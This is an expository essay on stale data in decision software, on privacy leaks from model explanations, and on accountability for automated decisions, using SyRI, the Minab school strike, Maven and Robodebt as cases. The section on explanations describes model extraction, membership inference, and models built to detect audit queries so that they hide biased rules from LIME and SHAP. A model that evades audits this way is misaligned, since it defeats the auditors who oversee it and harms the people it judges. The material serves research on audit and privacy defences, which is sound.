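lifetime = smallest error that would change the decision / fastest plausible rate of change

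Suppose the forecast would cross the 0.40 threshold if the river were 0.9 metres lower, and the river can fall by 0.3 metres an hour. The reading from 21:00 can then be relied on for three hours, until midnight. On another night, an error of 0.15 metres might be enough to change the advice, and a reading could be relied on for only half an hour. A fixed age limit for every gauge's readings would be too strict on the first night or too loose on the second.

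A recommendation should expire as soon as any input that could change it expires. If a gauge reading is valid until midnight and a rainfall figure until 22:45, the recommendation is valid until 22:45.

The formula doesn't work for facts that change suddenly. A bridge that has been open for years can close in a minute, and an empty warehouse can become a shelter in an afternoon. Officials should check such facts immediately before any action they can't undo, even if they checked them recently.

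Documents need expiry dates as well. A search tool that scores passages by how well they match a question may rank last year's evacuation plan above this year's. The assistant could then cite the old plan accurately and still send people to a closed road. Whoever issues a new plan should mark the old one as replaced, and ordinary searches should exclude it.

Models also go out of date. Retraining them on recent data corrects for drift, but every new record gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. The office can hold new records back until staff have compared them with a second source, though the model will then be slightly less current.

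### Warnings and forced checks

The mildest control on stale data is a freshness warning, such as "gauge reading three hours old". It leaves the decision to the official, but staff learn to ignore a warning that appears every evening. A more useful warning also shows how much the old reading affects the result, for example "0.70 with the 21:00 reading, 0.30 without it, threshold 0.40".

Under forced re-verification, the software withholds its recommendation until someone has checked the expired item. The office should use this only when the item could change the advice. To find out whether it could, staff can have the software run the model with a range of plausible river levels, and without the gauge. If some forecasts fall above the threshold and some below, as 0.70 and 0.30 do for a threshold of 0.40, the official has to check the river level first. If the threshold were 0.20, both forecasts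 would support evacuation, and waiting for a check would only lose time.

The software should keep showing the forecasts while it withholds the recommendation. It also needs an override that records the official's name and reason. Without one, the control against stale data could prevent a timely evacuation when the order has to go out before anyone can reach the river.

A forced check is worthless if the official can pass it by clicking "confirm", because that only puts a new date on the old reading. The software should require new evidence, such as a fresh signed reading, or the name of someone who has just looked at the river and the level they saw.

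## When an explanation reveals protected information

When a gauge reading is old, the flood office's software shows two forecasts to the official, 0.70 with the reading and 0.30 without it. The comparison is useful because it accurately shows the reading's effect on the forecast. But if the gauge is a confidential sensor that a security service has hidden near a dam across the border, anyone who sees the comparison learns that the office has a source upstream and how much the forecast depends on it.

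A faithful explanation reveals information about the model, its training data and the sources of the current inputs. Some of that information may be secret or personal, and some may help people game the system. For example, a claimant could learn which answers keep a fraud score low. A false explanation could protect all of this information but would mislead the official, so the office has to decide who may see the faithful explanation.

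### What a single share gives away

Deleting the sensor's name from the explanation would not hide its contribution. SHAP's shares must add up to the difference between the forecast and the average, so if the office publishes the forecast of 0.70, the average of 0.10 and rainfall's share of 0.325, a reader can calculate that something unnamed contributed 0.275.

A share can also reveal the reading behind it. If the model is linear and treats its inputs as independent, then

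share = weight × (tonight's value − average value)

Suppose the weight is 0.10 per metre and the average level is 1.35 metres. A share of 0.275 then means the river is at 4.1 metres, which is 2.75 metres above average.

An attacker can often estimate the weight and the average by submitting invented cases and studying the explanations. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, researchers learned from their own queries how machine-learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM turned inputs into shares, then reconstructed other customers' inputs from those customers' explanations. They recovered the most important inputs most reliably, and an explanation has to mention those inputs. In another study, researchers inferred people's race or sex from explanations of models that had never received either. They could do this because other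 inputs were correlated with race and sex.

### Copying a model from its explanations

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations that give the model's gradient, meaning how much the output would change for a small change in each input. In a linear model the gradient consists of the weights, so one explanation reveals the whole model.

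Recovering a neural network's weights takes more work. The network in the proof has one hidden layer of h units, and its slopes change only at the borders between regions of possible inputs, where a unit switches on or off. The algorithm searches for these borders along a line by repeatedly halving the interval. The change in slope at each border reveals one unit's weights except for their sign, which a second step determines. This takes roughly h log h queries. Someone who saw only the outputs would need at least about d × h, where d is the number of inputs. The saving is therefore large for an image with hundreds of pixels and small for a flood model with two inputs.

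Milli and colleagues also tested a more general method, training a new network to match both the outputs and the slopes of the one they wanted to copy.

| Model copied | Queries with slopes | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, small photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

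For two larger networks trained on photographs, slopes cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the slopes over slightly altered inputs, which is commonly done to make such explanations easier to read, gave almost no protection.

Later work has extended the result to other kinds of explanation. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used 1,000 queries with counterfactual explanations to copy an income classifier. The copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. They also describe an attack that rebuilt decision trees exactly. Query limits help less as attacks need fewer queries, and an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. Results vary by explanation method, however, and in one study, LIME and SHAP explanations of individual pixels were too uninformative to help copy an image model.

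A copied flood model would do the public little harm, but people could use a copied fraud model to test privately which answers avoid an investigation. The risk depends on the model's inputs, since people can give a false address but can't change their age to lower a score. If they can lower the score only by declaring all their income, an agency should want them to know that.

### Finding out who was in the training data

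If an agency trains a model on past fraud investigations, the mere fact that someone's record is in the training data is sensitive. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal it. They gave the attacker a set of records, half of them from the training data, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker measured the spread of the slopes in each record's explanation:

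spread = Σ (slope − average slope)²

The attacker classed a record as a training case if the spread was below a threshold. A model tends to be more certain about cases it was trained on, so small changes to those cases barely alter its output and the slopes stay close to zero.

Shokri and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. The attacks did better than guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but not on census data, the records of diabetic patients or two sets of photographs. The Texas model had overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training data and 52% on new cases, while the census model scored 85% on both. The photograph models had also overfitted, but their slopes varied too much from one image to the next for the attacks to work.

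Explanations did not help an attacker who already had a stronger signal, such as the model's error on each record. They matter most when an agency releases only a decision and its reasons, as in a refusal letter.

Explanations that cite influential past cases are much riskier, because they reveal training records directly. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost all of some datasets by choosing queries carefully. Unusual records influence a model more, so members of minorities were at particular risk.

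In small tests, attacks using LIME explanations did no better than guessing, and Shokri and colleagues conjectured that similar methods were safe. Later attacks provide evidence against that conjecture. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that used seven explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to choose which parts of an image to alter, then tracked how the model's confidence fell. They report AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931, although a version without explanations also beat older attacks. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had reported.

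The danger depends on how many people the attacker is considering. One attack on a home-credit model used the distance between each case and its counterfactual. It identified 5.13% of the training cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At those rates, an attacker considering 1,000 people in the training data and 1,000 outside it would make 51 correct identifications and 10 false ones. With 99,000 people outside it, the attacker would still make 51 correct identifications, but 990 false ones. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who already has a short list, such as a gang that suspects a few of its members of talking to the police.

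### Models built to look innocent

An agency worried about these leaks might keep its model secret and release only explanations. A dishonest supplier could take advantage of that. LIME and SHAP question a model about altered cases, many of them unrealistic. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise such cases and built it into a model:

output = biased rule, if the case looks real; harmless rule, if it looks artificial

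The biased rule used only race, or only gender in a credit dataset. The harmless rule used one or two unrelated features. In the COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants, the version built to fool LIME applied the biased rule to every real case in the test set, yet LIME always ranked an unrelated feature first. The version built to fool SHAP kept race out of first place in 84% of cases and matched the biased rule in 91%. On the other two datasets, it matched the biased rule only 75% and 80% of the time, so fooling SHAP meant discriminating less often than the supplier intended.

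Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor should not say in advance which method the audit will use, although a supplier can prepare for both. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated this kind of attack in ten experiments. With one exception, LIME and SHAP identified the sensitive feature as most important in no more than 5% of cases. The paper's own method did identify the feature, but it might not withstand an attack designed against it.

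*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that auditors can be deceived as long as they rely on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. An agency can also mislead people with a model that wasn't built to deceive. When several counterfactual explanations are valid, the agency can choose one that leaves out a sensitive attribute, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026).

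*ExpProof* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that let a supplier show it calculated an explanation correctly from a particular model without revealing the model. These proofs would stop a supplier from inventing explanations, but they would not stop Slack's trick, because LIME's calculations there were correct. But someone who could read the code would have a good chance of finding the detector.

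### What protection costs

The strongest general protection for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect. For any possible result,

chance with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it

In differential privacy, a smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7. An explanation calculated only from a model trained with differential privacy has the same protection. But the guarantee doesn't cover new inputs, which weren't in the training data, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

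Training with this noise reduces accuracy. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that accuracy fell further as the privacy budget became stricter, while measures of the explanations' faithfulness stayed roughly stable. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) nevertheless concludes that widely used explanation methods do not work well with models trained this way, because the results cannot stand in for explanations of the ordinary model, trained without noise. These findings are compatible because an explanation can be faithful to the private model and still differ from the ordinary model's explanation. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports that, in models made of many decision trees, the consistency between private and ordinary explanations depended on the number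 of trees, not on the privacy budget.

An agency can instead add noise to the explanation, which leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Ben Hmida and colleagues cut leakage about training data by 46.5% to 95% by adding noise to the shares, capping extreme ones and hiding some. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. These tests used images, so a benefits agency would have to repeat them on its own records. Noise may damage counterfactuals more. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) found that even slight noise could alter them and that more noise made them less realistic, which is a serious fault in advice to a refused applicant.

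Noise is a poor way to hide one of tonight's readings. The usual method adds noise with an average size of

(largest change that the secret could make to the share) / ε

If the sensor's reading could change its share by as much as 0.60, differential privacy with ε = 1 would add noise with an average size of 0.60, more than twice the share of 0.275. Reducing that average to 0.03 would require ε = 20, which would allow the probability of a given output to change by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, depending on the reading. That guarantee would be worthless, so the office has to either show the share without noise or withhold it.

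### SyRI

The Dutch government withheld nearly everything about SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked tax, work, housing and benefit records to find possible fraud. If the software flagged someone as worth investigating, a minister could send a "risk report" to the participating agencies. Nobody notified the people concerned, although they could ask whether they were in the register. Several SyRI projects covered particular neighbourhoods in Rotterdam and other cities.

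Civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union federation sued the Dutch government over SyRI. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to them. In February 2020, The Hague District Court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). It ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the convention and had no binding effect. In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) describe this as one of the first times that Article 8 had halted a welfare authority's automated system.

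The court accepted that fighting fraud could justify using a very wide range of records, according to a summary from the University of Antwerp. But it was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked, and the secrecy made it almost impossible for people under suspicion to challenge the decision to investigate them, Human Rights Watch (2020) reported. The judges could not establish what SyRI was. They saw no sign that it used deep learning or data mining, but the law would have allowed both, according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*.

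The court objected to the lack of insight into SyRI's model without other legal safeguards to make up for it. The judgment therefore does not require agencies to publish every fraud model, and it does not rule out a model that an independent body can inspect but the public cannot. Nor is it evidence that SyRI's scores were wrong, because nobody outside the government could check them.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

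The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has since described how such a body could work. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the main question in the dispute was whether trade secrets could justify withholding the answer.

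The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation responsible for an automated decision to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment. The description must let the person understand which of their data the organisation used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

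That last suggestion amounts to a counterfactual, a kind of explanation that researchers have used to copy models. The risk is small when each applicant gets one about their own case, but it would be much greater with an online tool that answers unlimited "what if" questions.

If an organisation believes that the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. An agency that bought its benefits model from a company could not refuse to explain a decision just by citing the contract, at least where the model's output counts as an automated decision, as the credit score did in *SCHUFA*.

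### The double black box

The GDPR does not apply to national security, where secrecy is normal. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes security agencies' secret work harder to oversee. The outer box is classification, which hides their work from the public, and the inner box is the AI, whose workings even the agencies may not understand.

Deeks is most concerned about the effect on people who have access to classified national security work. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether an intelligence report relied on AI or why an AI-powered weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks proposes an expert board with access to classified information and a law on high-risk national security AI that would require reports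 to Congress. She also wants agencies to explain publicly why they use AI in decisions and how they keep it within the law.

Defenders of secrecy have a good case against publishing explanations of particular decisions. An adversary who learns which sensor changed a forecast can jam it or send false readings, and nobody can take the information back. The attack studies strengthen this case because explanations that each reveal little can together reveal most of a model. Outsiders also have difficulty judging which detail an adversary lacks.

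These concerns do not justify keeping the explanation from an inspector with the right clearance, and they are a weaker argument against publishing general rules and test results. Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that Congress has required the US government to review important opinions of its secret surveillance court for release. The published versions, often partly redacted, have shown how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules.

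Patel also doubts that reporting to Congress would be enough. The existing reporting models, for covert action and the use of armed force, are based on separate events that an agency can report. A system that supports commanders may run all day and produce thousands of outputs, so Congress would have to decide which ones it wants reported.

### Who sees which explanation

Australia's technical standard for government AI suggests fitting explanations to the user's role. *Statement 5* requires agencies to explain a system's capabilities and limits, which may include "persona level explainability adhering to need-to-know principles". The standard doesn't define the levels, but the flood office could use four.

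| Reader | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Resident | Rain and river conditions make a flood likely tonight. |
| Duty official | Together they raised the forecast from 0.10 to 0.70. It would be 0.30 without one confidential source, which a cleared colleague checked at 22:40. |
| Cleared reviewer | The sensor's location, readings and past faults, and the model itself |
| Later inquiry | All of this, with the model version, settings and random seed, under seal until the inquiry begins |

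The duty official doesn't need to know where the sensor is, but does need to know that the decision depends on it, because 0.30 is below the threshold of 0.40. Someone with the clearance to check the sensor therefore has to be on duty during a storm. Otherwise, the official loses the best safeguard against a faulty reading because of need-to-know restrictions.

The office should design the levels of explanation together, since readers can combine them. A mayor who receives the total and a contractor who receives the rainfall share could together work out the sensor's share. Stored explanations also need the same protection as the audit record. Oksuz and colleagues note that several attacks start with the attacker stealing or intercepting an explanation written for somebody else.

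A cleared reviewer is the best defence against a model like Slack's, because the reviewer can inspect the code and run tests that the supplier did not expect. But the reviewer hears only one side. A claimant may know that a record belongs to someone else with the same name, but can't point this out without knowing that the record was used. When an agency makes a decision about an individual, it should therefore disclose at least the facts about that person that it relied on, even if it keeps the weights and the other sources secret.

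Summaries that omit sources are quick to produce and easy to abuse. Suppose a flood warning relies partly on a secret sensor. A summary that attributes the warning to "rain and river conditions" is true and doesn't mention the sensor. One that says "heavy rain caused the warning" also protects the sensor, but it is false. A reviewer who has seen the full explanation should confirm that the summary does not mislead. Even with a perfect summary, the decision itself can reveal protected information. If a neighbouring government runs a similar model on public data and gets a flood probability of 0.30, an evacuation order will suggest that the flood office has other information. The office and the security service should agree before the storm that a warning may go out even if it exposes the sensor.

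A sealed record doesn't help the official or the residents that night, but it lets an inquiry see the real reasons later if the agency can't alter or destroy it. The office could encrypt the record, give a court the key, and deposit a cryptographic hash of the record with an outside body. The office also has to decide how long to keep the record. The SyRI law required the government to delete the data within two years, which protected people's privacy but would have left an inquiry in the third year with nothing to examine. The office could instead delete each record once the time for appeals has passed, unless someone has died or a court has ordered it to wait.

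## Accountability for decisions made in a crisis

Suppose an inquiry opens the sealed record and finds that the duty official ordered an evacuation at 00:55, that the software had recommended it, and that the gauge was stuck. The record shows who did what, but the inquiry must still decide who should be held accountable for the evacuation.

Accountability is a named person's or body's duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship with a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The person may then face consequences. A minister is only partly accountable if parliament can ask questions but can't get the documents.

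Accountability differs from causal responsibility, which concerns what caused the outcome. The stuck gauge caused the needless evacuation, but it cannot be held accountable because nobody can question it. Accountability also differs from legal liability, which exists only where a law lets a court impose a penalty or order compensation. A state may owe compensation even if no official did anything wrong, and an official may behave badly without breaking a law. Formal sign-off shows whose name is on the order, but not whether that person could realistically have decided otherwise.

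Different kinds of responsibility can fall on different people or institutions. A technician skipped the gauge's inspection, the duty official signed the order, the district pays the shopkeepers, and the director who cut the maintenance budget has the most to explain.

### "A human approved it"

Governments and suppliers often defend AI advice by saying that a human official made the final decision and is therefore accountable for it. If "accountable" means only that the official must explain the decision, approving it is enough to make them accountable. If it means that the official deserves the blame, the argument holds only if they also had time to check the advice, the information needed to check it, the authority to reject it, and a reason to doubt it.

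Review time has to be measured per decision. An analyst who must review 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each on average, however conscientious they are, so whoever set that workload also decided how much checking would happen.

The official must be able to find the information. If an inspector recorded the gauge's fault in another agency's database, the government had the information but the duty official did not. Even a faithful explanation of the forecast would not have revealed the fault.

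Officials may have formal authority to reject an AI system's advice but be unable to use it in practice. If they must justify every rejection in writing but can accept advice with a click, a wrong rejection is riskier for their careers than a wrong acceptance. An agency can check for this problem by looking at how often its officials reject advice and what happens to them afterwards. If nobody has rejected any in five years, either the advice has been very good or officials are not really free to reject it.

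Officials can't check every forecast, so they should be blamed for not checking one only if there was some sign that it needed checking, such as two gauge failures the previous winter. A long run of accurate forecasts is a sensible reason for trust, but it also encourages automation bias. Officials who switched off the warnings can't excuse themselves by saying they saw none.

If a duty official lacked the time, information or authority to make a sound decision in a crisis, blame may move to whoever took these away. One example is a director who cut the maintenance budget despite having months to think, an engineer's report, control of the money and a written warning. But the director, like the duty official, is to blame only if they had enough time, information and authority and could have foreseen the fault. Sometimes nobody is to blame because nobody could have foreseen it, but the government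 still owes the affected residents an explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though a car's crumple zone protects the driver rather than the machine.

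One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. A presidential commission found that the operators had made the accident worse, but it also blamed their training, the control room's design, and the failure of the manufacturer and the regulator to pass on the lessons of a similar incident 18 months earlier.

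The usual reply is that commanders have always answered for advice they could not check, since no general re-examines every photograph. The Navy removed the captain of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* from command after the ship collided with a container ship in 2017 and seven sailors died, even though he was in his cabin at the time. Such strict accountability gives captains a strong reason to train their crews well.

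This reply is convincing for commanders because they can train their staff, slow the work down and refuse to rely on a source. It extends to AI only if commanders have similar power over the software. They would need to see its test results and known faults, and be able to stop using it. Even then, military law does not judge commanders by results alone. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unjustified destruction in northern Norway because the information he had made it seem militarily necessary, although he was mistaken.

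The reply is a much weaker justification for blaming an analyst who approves the two-hundredth recommendation of a shift, because the analyst didn't choose the software or the workload. An organisation can hold its commander to a strict standard without making the analyst take the blame for the system's failures, provided that its inquiries examine the analyst's workload as well as the decision to approve.

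### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Much of the public argument has been about whether to blame AI or people. The US military has not published its review, so the answer depends heavily on which claims public evidence supports.

The Iranian school that was struck stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that "the building of the school was the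 intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base, as Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, acknowledged that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The US government had not formally accepted responsibility when the mission reported in September.

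The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed a war crime. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the report isn't binding. The mission drew on 73 interviews, satellite images and video, but the US government did not answer its requests for information.

Accounts of the charge differ. Associated Press and Shalev quote a finding of indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Either way, evidence that someone aimed at the building does not show that they knew it was a school. If they believed it was a military building, the main question is whether they did everything feasible to check.

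Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), which revealed the military's preliminary finding of US responsibility in March, reported at least 175 deaths. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has since identified 157 of the dead by name.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as Associated Press reports | 168 | Most |
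| The Intercept, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a foetus | 120 students |
| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

Some outlets instead cite state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor's figure replaced the earlier 168 after what the office called detailed investigations. The named count is the best supported, but the UN mission and Airwars may have used some of the same sources, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

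In September Bloomberg published an account of the unreleased review, citing unnamed officials involved in it. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven, the military's targeting platform, included the site among its recommended targets. EconoTimes also reports that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that the platform had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

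Erfan (2026) gives more of Bloomberg's detail in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike. Erfan runs a partisan newsletter, and the headline goes further than the article, which lists AI as one of several failures.

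ProPublica had reported the staff cuts months earlier from its own sources. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme begun in 2022 that called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, though nobody can test that claim for a particular strike.

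Accounts differ on whether the software warned staff about outdated intelligence. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. But *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, in The New Arab, cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software. The difference matters for blame, because staff who dismissed a warning had a reason to doubt the intelligence, while staff who wrongly relied on Maven to flag problems may not have had one.

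Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If this statement and the staff's reported expectation are both accurate, each side thought catching old intelligence was someone else's job. A contract should assign that responsibility before a war starts.

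Nothing Bloomberg reported suggests that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. Military investigators also examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

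Outdated records can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had put a Yugoslav military agency at the wrong address, and the databases meant for catching such mistakes did not have the embassy's new location. The bombing killed three people. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven helped an error it had not created at Minab get through a process that had lost several of its checks.

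### Who could have stopped it?

Bloomberg reported that the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Working all 24 hours, Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist could have spent at most 86 seconds on each target, and the former team of ten about 14 minutes. Even the full team would therefore have had to do most of its checking before the war.

If the reporting is accurate, there was time for that, because an image showing a school had existed for eight years and an analyst's note for about seven. The government had the information, but the people who approved the target apparently did not see it. The commander could presumably have removed a site from the list, but it is unknown whether a junior analyst could in practice have delayed the opening attack. Whether anyone had a specific reason to doubt the target depends on the disputed warnings.

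On this evidence, the person who approved the strike owes an explanation, but there is a stronger case for blaming those who ran the database, cut the reviewers and set the pace. They had more time and power to prevent the error. This assessment could change if, for example, the published review shows that the approving officer saw and dismissed a warning.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. Maven still can't correct the official intelligence database, so the same error could recur when someone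 next uses it to draw up a target list.

The changes address the reported faults, but their value depends on how staff respond to flags. If CNN's sources are right, people ignored warnings that already existed. A better detector could also make staff less careful with the targets it doesn't flag. The military could test for both problems by planting outdated records in exercises and counting how many reach the final list.

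### What Somalia can show

Maven's algorithms had been in use for more than eight years before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept, examines their early use in Somalia, where they were introduced in December 2017. It reports that civilian harm rose afterward and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

This is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the number of US strikes rose over the next two years. More strikes can kill more civilians in total even if each strike is more accurate. If 30 strikes kill 12 civilians and 60 later strikes kill 18, deaths rise by half while deaths per strike fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is classified, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the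 rest.

The analysis is a better answer to claims that AI has already made strikes safer. The Pentagon has the records to support such a claim, and it could publish error rates for AI-assisted and unassisted strikes without naming targets.

Shabibi also links AI more directly to a particular strike in Syria. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severed another's arm. The survivor, a farm worker, said that they were driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only this year, from Katrina Manson's book on the project. Detecting a vehicle doesn't establish who is in it, and for seven years nobody outside the military could ask whether the commander had assumed that it did.

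### Robodebt, where there was time

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person had earned in each one. The scheme was not a response to an emergency, and it did not use machine learning.

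Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half while earning nothing. Averaged over the year, the income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would wrongly flag the person as having hidden earnings and owing money, even though anyone could follow the calculation.

In 2023, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Australia's Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. It had dropped much of the work staff used to do to confirm debts and left recipients to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

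Some people did check whether the scheme was lawful, but no senior official acted on their answers. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against debts calculated this way, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. A law firm's draft advice in 2018 was also unfavourable, and the department left it as a draft.

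The four premises fit Robodebt's senior officials much better than they fit an analyst on the first day of a war. Those officials had years, legal advice, authority over the scheme and repeated reasons to doubt it. In 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left. More time alone would therefore not guarantee better decisions at Minab or in a flood office, because someone must also be obliged to respond when a check finds a fault.

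### Who can check afterwards

An inquiry needs the power to get the system's records and staff who understand the system. In the US, several bodies that could review military AI have recently lost staff or independence.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which a central digital and AI office oversees. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. The Pentagon reported 378 AI uses at the time, or 126 for each filled post, though this ratio somewhat overstates the problem because the military services have their own Responsible AI leads. The programme's coordinating council also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI*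 (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department had problems during this gap that discussion could have helped to solve. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing needs.

A second GAO report, from June, covers the office that independently tests whether new weapons work. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 in May 2025, though staffing had risen to 45 by September. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or ended, so not every removal reduced scrutiny. But the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, and one of the divisions it closed had handled emerging technologies. GAO found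 a greater risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

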